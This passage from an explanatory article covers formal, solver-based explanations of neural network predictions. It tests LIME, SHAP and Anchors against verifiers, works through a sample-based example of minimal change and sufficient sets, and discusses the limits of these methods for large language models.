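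The size of a network doesn't predict the running time well. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), the running time of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, grew only moderately with the number of layers. In the experiments by Kar and colleagues on all ten digits, a network with 128 hidden neurons took 16 minutes to explain, while one with 32 took an hour. Marques-Silva's classification moved neural networks from "ineffective" in 2022 to "some practical scalability" by 2024, and the later label seems a fair description of these results.

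### Using a solver to check other explanations

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used solver queries like these to test heuristic explanations, including those from LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and reported that the explanations did poorly.

The lender's third applicant, who has a high income, savings and a guarantor and gets the loan, shows how such a check works. An anchor is already a set of conditions, but LIME and SHAP give scores, so one first has to select the top features. SHAP's top feature for this applicant is income. The solver finds the exception (1,0,0), an applicant with a high income but no savings or guarantor, so a high income alone doesn't guarantee approval. Adding savings fixes the explanation, since {I, S} has no exceptions. An explanation that listed all three features would also pass the check, but deletion would then remove either savings or the guarantor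 as redundant.

LIME and SHAP aren't designed to find features that guarantee the prediction, so failing this check only shows that one shouldn't use them for that purpose. Anchors is designed to find nearly sufficient features, but it has also done poorly in later checks. In the experiments by Bassan and colleagues, its explanations were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. The free pixels could change only slightly in this test, which should have made it easier to pass. But a verifier looks for the worst combination of hundreds of small changes, which Anchors is unlikely to find by sampling.

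Kar and colleagues tested SHAP differently, using networks in which some pixels have no connection to any neuron. These pixels can't affect the output, so they can't belong to a minimal sufficient set. Of the pixels that SHAP scored above a chosen threshold, 47% on average were unconnected. An exact marginal SHAP score for an unused feature is always zero, so the error must come from the program's estimates, and a higher threshold might have removed some of it. The share fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million, which is still high for anyone who uses SHAP to find out which inputs a network ignores.

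### Explanations from a recorded sample

If a model is too large for a solver, or if its owner won't reveal how it works, one can still reason exactly about a recorded sample of its behaviour. Here is the seven-input example from Marques-Silva's talk in full, with the instance in the last row:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
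| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We find the change sets by comparing the instance with each row that has the other prediction and noting which features differ. From top to bottom, the rows give {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The first two contain smaller sets from the list, so the minimal change sets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Their minimal hitting sets are the minimal sufficient sets given earlier, {1} and {2, 4}.

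The calculation is fast because a sample can't have more minimal change sets than rows. Finding one minimal sufficient set also takes polynomial time, but finding a smallest one is NP-hard, even for a plain table. Létoffé and colleagues report that nuSHAP, which relies on tests of this kind, took 49 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 281 for SHAP.

The guarantee covers only the seven rows. Suppose the model predicts 0 for a new input, (0,1,0,1). This input has the instance's values for features 2 and 4, so {2, 4} is no longer sufficient. The new row adds the change set {1, 3}, and the minimal sufficient sets become {1} and {2, 3, 4}.

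Change sets from a sample are more dependable than sufficient sets from a sample, because each change set comes from an input that got a different prediction. Making those changes will therefore work on the full model too, though further data might show that fewer changes are enough. An applicant could act on a change set from a sample with some confidence, but a bank shouldn't tell anyone that a sufficient set from a sample guarantees their refusal.

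### Large language models

Researchers have rarely applied exact methods to language. Bassan and colleagues tested theirs on a medical safety dataset, the only language dataset in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Their method took 0.66 seconds per explanation, but the network is small and has few of the non-linear neurons that make verification hard. The permitted changes also apply to a numerical representation of the sentence, so the guarantee doesn't directly show which words could change.

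A large language model has billions of parameters, while the verifiers above already work poorly on networks with a few layers. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, though they expect their method to improve as verifiers do. The definitions also require a clear answer to whether two predictions are the same. That is simple for a model that approves or refuses loans, but for one that writes a paragraph, somebody would first have to decide which paragraphs count as the same answer.

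The sample-based method avoids the first problem and, for some tasks, the second. Suppose a company uses a language model to label customers' emails as urgent or not. It could delete different parts of one email, record the model's label for a few thousand versions, and calculate minimal change sets and sufficient sets from the results, provided the model always gives the same label to the same text. The company would then know which deletions had changed the label. It would also know which phrases had been enough to keep the email "urgent" in every version it tried, but it couldn't rule out exceptions among the untested versions.
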